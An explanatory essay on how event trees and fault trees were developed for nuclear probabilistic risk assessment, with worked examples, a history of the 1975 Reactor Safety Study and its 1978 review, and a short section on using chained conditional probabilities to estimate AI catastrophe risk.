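# Event trees and fault trees from nuclear risk assessment as precedents for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

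## What are event trees and fault trees, and what is an AI risk chain?

Event trees and fault trees are diagrams that engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to estimate from past records. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. They are the main tools of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method of estimating how often accidents happen and how bad they are by modelling the sequences of failures that lead to them. American nuclear engineers first applied PRA to whole power plants in the 1970s, and nuclear regulators still use it. More recently, people estimating the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe have borrowed part of the method. They split the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability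 and multiply the probabilities.

### An accident that had not happened

A large release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant requires the fuel in the reactor core to melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first PRA of full scope, counted some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation in which no fuel had melted. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, and the count covered only water-cooled reactors of the kind then in American service.)

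Two hundred reactor-years without a core melt could not rule out an accident rate that nobody would have tolerated. If cores melted at an average rate of one per 67 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no melts in 200 reactor-years. At that rate, the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 would have roughly three core melts every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, acknowledges that there was too little operating experience to estimate the risk of rare accidents the way an insurer would, from past claims.

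The government's earlier study had estimated how severe a reactor accident could be but largely left out how likely one was. In 1957 Congress was considering a law to indemnify the public against reactor accidents and wanted to know how much one could cost. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. The analysts calculated the effects of the worst accident they thought possible at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the staff historian of the Commission's successor, gives the upper estimates as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries.

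WASH-740 reported a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year for such an accident. The Commission got this figure by polling experts, not by calculation, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be known.

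An attempt to do better in 1964 and 1965 produced two estimates that differed by a factor of at least 200,000. One contractor used the little operating data that existed and estimated at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which still allowed two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams, and gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock reports that the regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the Commission did not publish the update.

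Until the mid-1960s, the nuclear industry argued that the containment building would keep the radioactivity in, whatever happened to the core. In 1966, reviewers of two proposed plants realised that a molten core in a large reactor might have enough energy to breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that engineers could no longer claim the damage described in WASH-740 was impossible, so they had to argue that it was very improbable, and for that they needed a way to calculate its probability.

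### Running forward and running backward

The idea of treating a disaster as a chain of failures is older than the diagrams. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which ran plutonium reactors for the government, wrote a memorandum on the probability of disaster. He proposed studying each small malfunction or mistake in the chain separately, then combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers this way. According to Bartel, the staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, their failure data did not suit the statistical methods, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

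Trees made it easier to keep track of the paths. Fault trees came out of missile engineering in the early 1960s. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, who worked with A. Mearns around 1961 on the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. A document by Boeing, which later applied the technique to Minuteman, also places the invention at Bell but dates it to 1962. Event trees are a modified form of the decision trees that applied mathematicians had developed for business choices under uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the name changed because a reactor's safety systems are largely automatic, so few decisions occur along the way.

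An event tree begins with an initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. The analyst then lists the safeguards that ought to respond, in order, and splits the tree at each one into a branch for success and a branch for failure. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, walks through a small one. A pipe connected to the reactor vessel ruptures. The protection system should shut the reactor down. Either of two emergency pumps can then replace the lost water, after which another system has to carry heat away for as long as the core needs it. Three paths end in core damage:

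- both pumps fail;
- the first pump works, but the long-term heat removal fails;
- the first pump fails and the second works, but the long-term heat removal fails.

If the protection system fails to shut the reactor down, the path continues in a separate tree. Four safeguards have sixteen possible combinations of success and failure, but this tree needs only six paths because the second pump doesn't matter if the first one works.

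A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, to its possible causes. The analyst traces each cause to its own causes until reaching basic events, which are failures that need no further breakdown, such as a stuck valve or a switch left in the wrong position. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. For example, if a system fails when component A fails together with at least one of B and C, its tree has an AND gate that joins A with an OR gate over B and C.

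The analyst can use such a tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that suffice for the top event. Here they are A with B, and A with C. The failure of all three would also bring the system down, but that combination is not minimal, because A with either B or C is enough. A minimal cut set with only one member deserves immediate attention, because that single failure brings down the system.

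Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual for NASA, that a fault tree models only some of what can go wrong. It includes only the faults that contribute to one chosen top event, and only those the analyst considers realistic. It also treats every event as either a success or a failure, so the analyst must count a pump that delivers half its flow as one or the other.

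In a PRA, analysts use a fault tree to estimate the probability at each fork in the event tree. The top event of the fault tree is the failure branch of that fork. This lets them estimate the risk of an accident even when there are no past accidents to count. A complete emergency cooling system may never have failed in service, but pumps, pipes, valves, operators and maintenance crews fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission claimed this advantage in 1975, saying that analysts could estimate the likelihood of a system failure from data on the system's parts.

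### Two generators and a shared switchboard

This example works through the calculation for an invented plant, much simpler than any real one. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. In this plant, electric pumps cool the reactor, and their power normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, two backup generators start, and either can run the pumps alone. Both generators feed their power through the same switchgear.

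The initiating event is the loss of grid power, which happens 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years on average. This number is a frequency, measured in events per year, so it can exceed 1 if an event happens more than once a year. The other inputs are probabilities, which have no unit and lie between 0 and 1. Each generator has a 0.05 probability of failing when needed, and the switchgear has a 0.0005 probability of failing.

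The fault tree comes first, with "no backup power" as its top event. Below it sits an OR gate, because either of two things will cause it: the switchgear fails, or both generators fail. The generators go under an AND gate. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

For the OR gate one adds, giving

0.0025 + 0.0005 = 0.003.

Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the answer because it counts twice the case in which both generators and the switchgear fail. The exact figure is 0.00299875, but analysts usually ignore the difference when the probabilities are this small. The minimal cut sets are the two generators together and the switchgear alone. The switchgear is a hundred times less likely to fail than either generator, but it still accounts for a sixth of the total failure probability. Adding more generators can't make backup power fail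 less often than the switchgear does.

That 0.003 now goes into the event tree, along with one more probability. If the grid and backup power both fail, crews have some hours to restore power before the fuel overheats, and the probability that they don't restore it in time is 0.2.

| What follows the loss of grid power | Calculation | Times per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | 0.1 × 0.997 | 0.0997 |
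| Backup fails, power returns in time | 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.8 | 0.00024 |
| Backup fails, power does not return in time: core damage | 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.2 | 0.00006 |

The three rows add up to 0.1 because every loss of grid power ends in one of the three outcomes. Core damage occurs 0.00006 times per reactor-year, or once in about 16,700 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 such plants would therefore have a damaged core about once every 167 years on average.

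### The formula, and when it fails

In general, the frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event times the probability of each later failure in turn. Write I for the initiating event, f(I) for its frequency, and B₁, B₂ and so on for the failures that follow:

**f(sequence) = f(I) × P(B₁ | I) × P(B₂ | I, B₁) × P(B₃ | I, B₁, B₂) × …**

The upright bar means "given". P(B₂ | I, B₁) is a conditional probability: the chance of the second failure in those cases where the initiating event and the first failure have already happened. For the total, the analyst adds up every sequence that ends in core damage, over all initiating events:

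**F(core damage) = f(sequence 1) + f(sequence 2) + f(sequence 3) + …**

Plain addition is correct here because the paths through an event tree exclude one another. No single accident can follow two of them.

The formula with conditional probabilities always holds. Using unconditional probabilities instead is a mistake unless the steps are independent, meaning that the earlier ones happening doesn't change the chance of the later ones. Suppose repair crews miss the deadline in only 5 percent of all grid failures, most of which are minor. When the generators have failed too, crews miss it 20 percent of the time, the 0.2 in the example, because more of those cases involve ice storms and floods. An analyst who used 0.05 from the general records would put the probability of core damage at 0.000015, a quarter of the correct value.

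Experts can disagree widely about the inputs, as they did in 1969. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers, was worried that a routine disturbance would be followed by a failure of the emergency shutdown system. A plant typically had one such disturbance a year, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every thousand times it was needed. That implies 0.001 accidents per reactor-year, or about one a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. General Electric put the odds of the same accident at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, called "nonsense". Wellock notes that Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which one defect or fire disables several supposedly separate parts, and that a manufacturing defect had knocked out the shutdown relays at a West German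 reactor. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, later judged the tree method sound but the 1975 study's treatment of common-cause failure inadequate.

### One path through the tree

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that they draw inspiration from nuclear risk assessment, particularly the 1975 study, because it broke a complex failure into smaller events, put a probability on each and combined the probabilities. They doubt that the method will carry over to AI without significant adaptation.

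An AI risk chain is an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe made by multiplying the conditional probabilities of successive steps. For example, the steps might be that developers build a system capable of very great harm, the system acts against their intentions, nobody manages to stop it, and the damage grows to catastrophic size. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having occurred. In an event tree, the chain is the single path that takes the bad branch at every fork, and the sequence formula above gives its probability.

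Reactor sequences and AI risk chains usually differ in the kind of quantity they start from. A reactor sequence starts from a frequency, because events such as grid failures recur, so the result is a rate per reactor-year. An AI risk chain typically starts from the probability that something will have happened by a certain date, so the result is the probability of catastrophe over that period. AI has no counterpart to the fleet of similar plants in which a rate could be observed.

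A chain also leaves out the second formula, the sum, so it counts every other branch as safe. The four-step example requires the system to act against its developers' intentions, so it excludes a catastrophe in which the system does what a malicious owner wants. If such other routes exist, even a chain with perfect inputs gives only a lower limit on the total risk. The product equals the total risk only if every route to catastrophe passes through every step, and an author who claims this has to define the steps broadly enough to make it true.

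A chain also doesn't need fault trees to support its numbers. In the invented plant, the 0.003 for backup power came from failure rates for generators and switchgear, which an owner could check against test records. Someone building an AI risk chain can likewise break a step down into causes that have been observed and counted, or can write down a number that seems right, and the multiplication will look the same either way.

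## How did the 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimate the chance of a core melt?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioned the Reactor Safety Study in 1972, mainly because it needed an answer to WASH-740. Critics of nuclear power often cited that report, and an unpublished 1965 update had estimated even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update. According to Wellock, the AEC refused but promised him a new study instead, and assigned it to a few regulatory staff with a budget of about $200,000. They were busy with licence applications and made no progress.

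By the end of 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could not put off estimating the probability of severe accidents much longer. A federal court had ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews of new plants. The AEC had been leaving the worst accidents out of those reviews because it put their probability at about one in 100 million, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgment to support that number. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a large study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", and Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. The AEC hired Rasmussen as part-time director, and Saul Levine of the AEC staff ran the project from day to day.

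The AEC's general manager expected the study to supersede WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the failed estimates of 1965, was more nervous and didn't want Rasmussen to calculate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. Ramey dropped his objection in May 1973, when Rasmussen presented a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. Rasmussen had based this on the chance that the reactor vessel would burst, before doing much fault tree analysis.

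The study took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. Boeing and several national laboratories supplied analysts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) circulated a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment. Congress then abolished the AEC, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over the study and published the final report in October 1975.

### Two plants standing in for 100

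Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia is a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling-water reactor, which lets the water boil inside the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start up. The team then applied the results to the expected fleet of 100 reactors.

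The team argued that, if anything, this would overstate the risk. Both designs dated from 1966, and the AEC had tightened its safety requirements by 1971, when design work began on the 100th plant. For the same reason, the team advised against applying the results to more than 100 reactors or more than about five years ahead.

### The large pipe break, branch by branch

At first the team planned to rely on fault trees alone. Fault trees worked well for a single system, but they were poor at describing how one safety system affects another once an accident is under way, so the team added event trees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the method with a simplified tree for a large pipe break, which has five headings in the order in which they matter:

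- **Pipe break.** A pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water ruptures, leaving a hole more than about six inches across. Some of the water flashes to steam and blows out.
- **Electric power.** The pumps and controls of the safety systems need electricity.
- **Emergency cooling.** Pumps force new water into the reactor to keep the fuel from melting.
- **Removal of radioactive material.** Sprays wash radioactive material out of the air inside the containment building.
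- **Containment.** The building seals itself and holds in whatever remains.

Four safeguards again give 16 paths, but many are physically impossible. Without electricity, none of the other three safeguards can work, so the eight paths in which electricity fails reduce to one. If emergency cooling fails, the core melts and eventually breaches the containment. This rules out the two paths in which the core melts and the containment holds, leaving seven.

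| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Removal of radioactive material | Containment | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Holds | Does not melt |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | Does not melt |
| Works | Works | Fails | Holds | Does not melt |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Does not melt |
| Works | Fails | Works | Fails in time | Melts |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Fails in time | Melts |
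| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails in time | Melts |

Pruning the event tree saves work and also raises the estimates. Suppose a reactor has four safeguards, including electric power, and each fails once in 100 times. Losing power causes the other three to fail, so the probability that all four fail is one in 100. An analyst who treated the four failures as independent would put it at one in 100 million.

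In the full analysis of Surry, the team estimated that a large pipe break would happen 100 times per million reactor-years. In about 2 of those 100 cases, the emergency cooling system would fail to inject water. Part of that risk came from the break itself, because a fragment thrown off by the flywheel of a main coolant pump could disable the system. In about one more case, the injection would work but the cooling would fail later, when the system has to switch to recirculating water that has collected in the containment. An operator has to line up the system for that switch, and this last estimate depended largely on the chance of operator error.

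The other branches mattered much less. The team estimated that a large break combined with a loss of all power would happen about once in a billion reactor-years, and that a break in which the cooling worked but the containment failed to seal would happen about once in 5 million reactor-years. Altogether, they estimated that large pipe breaks would cause about 3 core melts per million reactor-years.

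If a system worked partially and the team couldn't calculate the effect, they counted it as failed. They also assumed that if any of the core melted, all of it would. Both assumptions push the estimate up. To remove pessimism they thought unwarranted, the team re-examined the sequences that contributed most to the risk.

### Where the branch probabilities came from

The team drew fault trees for almost every major safety system. The tree for electric power starts with an OR gate that joins the loss of alternating current, which runs the pumps, and the loss of direct current, which runs the controls. Under the loss of alternating current, an AND gate joins the failure of the grid and of the plant's own diesel generators. The analysts kept breaking failures down into their causes until they reached failures for which counts existed.

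American power reactors had too little operating history to supply most of the failure counts. The team filled the gap mainly with records from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, where pumps and valves work under conditions similar to those in a reactor's normal operation. Specialists then raised the failure rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam during an accident. The trees also included operator mistakes and equipment out of service for testing or repair, which in many cases added more to a system's chance of failure than broken hardware did.

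The resulting failure rates were rough. For most, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The team described each range with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. This shape suits a quantity that engineers know only to within some multiple, because it treats a value ten times the middle one as being as likely as a value one-tenth of it. An ordinary bell curve wide enough to reach ten times the middle value would also extend well below zero, and a failure rate can't be negative.

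The middle value is the median, so the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. The range should contain the true rate 90 percent of the time. Its top is the median multiplied by the error factor, and its bottom is the median divided by the error factor, so a range whose top is 100 times its bottom has an error factor of 10.

When two independent log-normal quantities are multiplied together, as along a path of an event tree, the medians multiply. The error factors E₁ and E₂ combine into a new one, E, by the rule

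**(ln E)² = (ln E₁)² + (ln E₂)²**

If the frequency of a pipe break has an error factor of 10 and the probability that the cooling fails has an error factor of 3, their product has an error factor of about 13. This is less than 30 because the two inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Most of the uncertainty comes from the pipe break, as Rasmussen's team also found in their large-break sequences. The team estimated the pipe-break frequency, the least certain number in the sequence, directly from failure data, without a fault tree.

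OR gates require addition, and no equally simple rule exists for adding log-normal quantities, so the team used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picked a random value for every failure rate from its distribution and worked through the tree. The results gave a median and a range. The team reported that with ranges this wide, the exact shape of the distributions made little difference.

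Rasmussen's team thought such poor data could still produce useful estimates, and argued that for very small probabilities an error of a factor of 10 or more often does no harm. That depends on the decision, because for a fleet of 100 reactors, a factor of 10 can be the difference between a core melt every 200 years and one every 20. The team's calculated probabilities also closely matched the records of whole systems failing, where such records existed, which is better evidence that the estimates were useful.

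### One in 20,000

The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 50 per million. With 100 reactors, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country would be about one in 200 each year. The estimate of 50 per million is an average over two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. Adding up the team's categories of core-melt accident gives about 60 per million reactor-years for Surry and 29 for Peach Bottom. The 100 reactors included about twice as many of the Surry type, and weighting the two plants in that proportion gives 50.

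The executive summary gives an error factor of 5 for its probabilities of nuclear accidents. If the same factor applies to core melt, the range runs from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year. The detailed tables show similar uncertainty for the largest category of core melts at Peach Bottom, with a median of 20 per million and a 90 percent range of 5 to 80 per million.

As a rough check, the team noted that commercial and military reactors together had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years with no accident affecting the public, which suggested a rate below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. This record only weakly supports the study's estimate, because even a rate of one in 1,000, which is 20 times the estimate, would give about a 14 percent chance of no such accidents over that period.

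### The accidents that mattered most

At Surry, large pipe breaks came well down the list.

| What starts the accident at Surry | How often it starts | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break, ½ to 2 inches | Once in 1,000 reactor-years | 20 |
| Shutdown, then loss of heat removal | About 10 shutdowns a year | 9 |
| Pipe break, 2 to 6 inches | Once in 3,300 reactor-years | 6 |
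| Failure of two check valves | Once in 250,000 reactor-years | 4 |
| Large pipe break, over 6 inches | Once in 10,000 reactor-years | 3 |
| Reactor vessel bursts | Once in 10 million reactor-years | 0.1 |

(The rows add up to less than 60, partly because medians of lopsided distributions don't add exactly and partly because the team moved some probability between categories to allow for errors in sorting the accidents.)

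Small breaks added more to the estimated chance of a core melt than large ones because they happen ten times as often, although each one seems easier to survive. The emergency cooling was no more likely to fail after a small break. But small breaks leave the reactor at high pressure, which requires different pumps, and those were not much more reliable than the pumps for large breaks.

The second row covers what engineers call transients, meaning disturbances that require the reactor to shut down. The most likely dangerous one began with a loss of grid power, which the team expected 0.2 times a year. Next, the auxiliary system that feeds water to the steam generators had to fail, with a probability of 0.00015. Finally, the grid had to stay down for more than about an hour, with a probability of 0.2:

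0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

That is 6 core melts per million reactor-years. The 0.00015 is conditional on losing the grid, as the sequence formula requires. With the grid working, the auxiliary system's probability of failure was only 0.00004. It was higher without the grid because the system's electric pumps then needed the diesel generators, one of which Surry's two reactors shared.

At Peach Bottom, transients accounted for nearly all of the estimated chance of a core melt. The team expected the plant to shut down about ten times a year and gave the heat-removal systems a 1.6 in a million chance of failing each time, which works out to 16 core melts per million reactor-years. Failure to stop the chain reaction added about 12 more.

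This ranking surprised regulators and, Wellock writes, Rasmussen too. The AEC had picked severe accidents, above all the sudden rupture of a large pipe, and required every plant to withstand them. In January 1972 it opened public hearings on whether emergency cooling would work well enough in such accidents. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that focusing on severe accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, and the study's estimates supported that argument. A burst reactor vessel, the basis of Rasmussen's rough estimate in 1973, would have added significantly to the risk only if it were at least 100 times more likely than the study estimated.

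The total also surprised regulators, who had come to think of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000. The team made this less alarming by distinguishing core melts from disasters. They expected most melted cores to sink through the containment floor into the ground, where the soil would trap much of the radioactive material. They estimated that only about one core melt in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year or so.

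### Two valves at Surry

The check valves in the table are one-way valves. At Surry, two of them in a row separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency cooling system built for 600. If both failed, the pressure would almost certainly burst the emergency system, and the reactor would lose its coolant and its emergency cooling together. The break would be in a building outside the containment, so radioactive material could escape without breaching the containment.

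Nobody could tell if one of the two valves in a row had stuck open, so the plant could lose the protection of a second valve and keep running until the other one failed as well. The team estimated that both valves would fail this way 4 times per million reactor-years. This accident accounted for only about 7 percent of Surry's estimated core melts but about half of the releases in the second-worst category. Testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely.

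This is probably the study's best example of what the method can do, because people could see that the valves needed testing without believing the figure of 4 per million. It also weakens the case for extending the results to 100 plants. The argument that newer plants were safer concerns the average design, but some of Surry's largest risks came from details that other plants might not have, such as its valve tests and its shared generator. Other plants could also have had weak points that the team never looked for.

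### Meteorites and air crashes

The executive summary opens with comparisons between reactors and other hazards. Ramey had wanted them. He added a section to the study in the style of Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1969 had proposed deciding how safe is safe enough by comparing the risks and benefits of different technologies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these average intervals between disasters in the United States:

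| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

Another table, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of everyday risks, gives a person's annual chance of dying as one in 4,000 from motor vehicles, one in 2 million from lightning and one in 5 billion from reactor accidents. To get the last number, the team multiplied the number of deaths in each possible accident by the accident's probability and added the results to get 0.00003 deaths per reactor-year. One hundred reactors would therefore cause 0.003 deaths a year on average. Divided among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor, that gives each person a one in 5 billion chance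 of dying.

The stated purpose of the comparisons was to put reactor risks in perspective. The summary describes these risks as "comparatively small" and leaves it to society to decide whether they are acceptable. Wellock notes that critics objected to comparing well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with highly uncertain calculations.

The comparisons also count only deaths within about a year of an accident, because the team had no figures for the delayed effects of the other hazards. For reactors, delayed deaths could far outnumber early ones. The worst accident the team considered had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year and would kill 3,300 people early. Cancer would then kill about 1,500 people a year for some 30 years, or roughly 45,000 more.

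## What did the 1978 review accept and reject?

The review began with a complaint from Congress, mainly about the executive summary. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear regulation, thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was claiming more for the study than it could support. In January 1979 he said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he was troubled that the study had been used to help pass a law limiting what companies would pay after a nuclear accident.

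In July 1977 the Commission set up a group of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It asked them to clarify what the study had achieved and where it fell short, assess outsiders' comments on it and the replies to them, examine the state of the method, and recommend whether and how regulators should use the method. The Commission deliberately included past critics of the study, defenders and people who had not been involved. Hendrie (1979), the Commission's chairman, lists members from three universities, two national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute.

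### A sound method and doubtful totals

Lewis and colleagues rejected the claim that event trees and fault trees are fundamentally flawed, because the trees are only a way of applying logic. They called the study a substantial advance and still the most complete single account of accident probabilities at reactors. They wanted the Commission to use the method more widely, and said its research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the importance of small pipe breaks, transients and human error.

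The group advised against using the study's absolute probabilities uncritically in regulation or public policy. It could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. The study's team had pushed the estimate up by often choosing pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and by giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. It had also pushed the estimate down by handling common-cause failures poorly and perhaps by missing some accidents altogether.

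The group was certain, however, that the team had understated the uncertainty. It considered an error factor of 5 too small but did not have time to work out a better one. On television, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that no one could tell. He thought the review showed that people knew less than they had believed about how safe nuclear power was, not that it was less safe.

### What was wrong with the numbers

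Much of the trouble came from sparse data. For some components, the team had derived a probability distribution from a few data points. Lewis and colleagues accepted this where nothing better existed, and they thought the team was right to borrow failure rates from other industries. But an estimate based on a few points is very uncertain, and the final risk estimate should reflect that. Borrowed rates add uncertainty because they may not hold in a reactor accident.

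The team fitted log-normal distributions to almost everything, which did less harm. Some of the data did not look log-normal at all, and in some cases every data point lay on one side of the fitted curve, but the group thought this was unlikely to put an estimate off by more than a factor of two or three.

The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Peach Bottom, for example, had an automatic device that many reactors lacked in 1975 and some still lacked in 1978. It switched off the recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10. The team attributed about 12 core melts per million reactor-years at Peach Bottom to failed shutdowns. Without the device that would be about 120, and the plant's total would rise from 29 to nearly 140. The lack of one device could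 therefore raise the total by almost the whole error factor of 5.

The team did not always carry the uncertainty of an input through to the result, even where it was known to be large. They left out the uncertainty about some of the ways a containment can fail, and they used an arbitrary formula for failures with a shared cause, which hid the uncertainty about several control rods failing together.

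The Reactor Safety Study also understated the uncertainty about cancer. It assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever a person's existing risk. If radiation instead multiplies the existing risk, which rises steeply with age, an accident would cause between 1.5 and 4 times as many cancer deaths, depending on how long the effect lasts. The review group thought the people who made the health estimates represented too narrow a range of scholarly opinion, and that this had narrowed the stated uncertainty.

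"Smoothing" was a different kind of mistake. The team had sorted accidents into categories by the size of the release. Because some accidents might be in the wrong category, they added 10 percent of each category's probability to each neighbouring category, without subtracting it from the original. The draft also added 1 percent to the categories two steps away. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977) notes that the draft's totals could therefore include as much as 122 percent of an accident's probability.

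Suppose one category has a probability of one in a million and its neighbour has a probability of one in a billion. Smoothing adds ten percent of the first probability, or 100 in a billion, to the second, which makes the rarer category about 100 times more likely. Almost all of its new probability comes from accidents that probably belong elsewhere. Smoothing had little effect on the study's overall risk estimate and made reactors look slightly worse, but Lewis and colleagues still called it "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong". They added that there would have been an outcry if it had made reactors look better.

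### Medians and means

Rasmussen's team reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. The mean is the average of the possible values of the true rate, weighted by their probability, and it gives the number of accidents to expect. For a log-normal distribution, the mean is always higher than the median because the high values lie further from the median than the low ones. For example, with a median of 50 core melts per million reactor-years and an error factor of 5, the range runs from 10 to 250.

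The size of the gap depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. Ninety percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle, so for an error factor E:

**σ = ln E ÷ 1.645**

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

When E is 5, σ is 0.978 and the mean is 1.61 times the median, or about 81 core melts per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a core melt among 100 reactors is about one in 124 each year, compared with one in 200 at the median rate.

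Lewis and colleagues thought this should never have become a major issue, because anyone who knows the median and the spread of a log-normal distribution can work out the mean. They blamed the team for not warning readers clearly enough. But the conversion gives the right answer only if the spread is right, and the group believed that the team's spread was too narrow. A wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays at 50:

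| Error factor | 90 percent range, per million reactor-years | Mean, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 to 250 | 81 |
| 10 | 5 to 500 | 133 |
| 20 | 2.5 to 1,000 | 262 |

With an error factor of 20, one would expect a core melt among 100 reactors about every 38 years, even though the median estimate would still be one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

### Calculations that nobody could follow

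The full study was nearly a foot thick. A reader trying to trace a calculation would go from the main report to one appendix and then another, often without finding the source. The team also didn't clearly label which numbers were measurements, model results or opinions. Lewis and colleagues said nobody had reason to trust a calculation they couldn't trace, though they did not assume it was wrong.

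It also made the study hard for outsiders to review. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final report. Many of the people qualified to check the work had jobs in the reactor industry, and the group suspected they might hold back criticism for that reason. The group found that the team had often been defensive towards those who did comment. Several critics had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as early deaths, but it had not. One reviewer, whose company had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft, told the group that 34 remained in the final report.

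Some of the team's replies were wrong or misleading. In answer to concerns about groundwater, the team wrote that the concentration of radioactive strontium reaching a small river would stay well below the permitted limit. Lewis's group calculated from the study's own figures that the concentration would be ten times the limit.

The team had defended fault trees with 50 comparisons in which observed and predicted failure rates agreed within a factor of 4. It did not mention that the successful predictions were for simple systems such as meters and switches, where a single component determines the failure rate. Those comparisons hardly test a fault tree, which has to combine the failures of many parts.

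### When data are lacking

Critics had also objected to the study's subjective probabilities, which are people's opinions expressed as numbers. Lewis and colleagues defended them as necessary and appropriate. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well over many races.

The review group said that people assigning subjective probabilities must have experience of the kind of event they are judging. Engineers who had worked with pumps and valves could meet this condition for many of the steps in an accident, and Rasmussen's team had used subjective probabilities only for such steps, not for a core melt as a whole. But nobody had experience of a reactor vessel bursting in a nuclear plant. The group wanted analysts to identify such cases clearly and to be especially cautious about any result that depended heavily on them, as Rasmussen's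 rough 1973 estimate did.

Comparing engineers to racetrack bettors sets a demanding standard, because bettors learn who won every race and can correct their judgment. An engineer may work a whole career without seeing the accident whose probability he has estimated.

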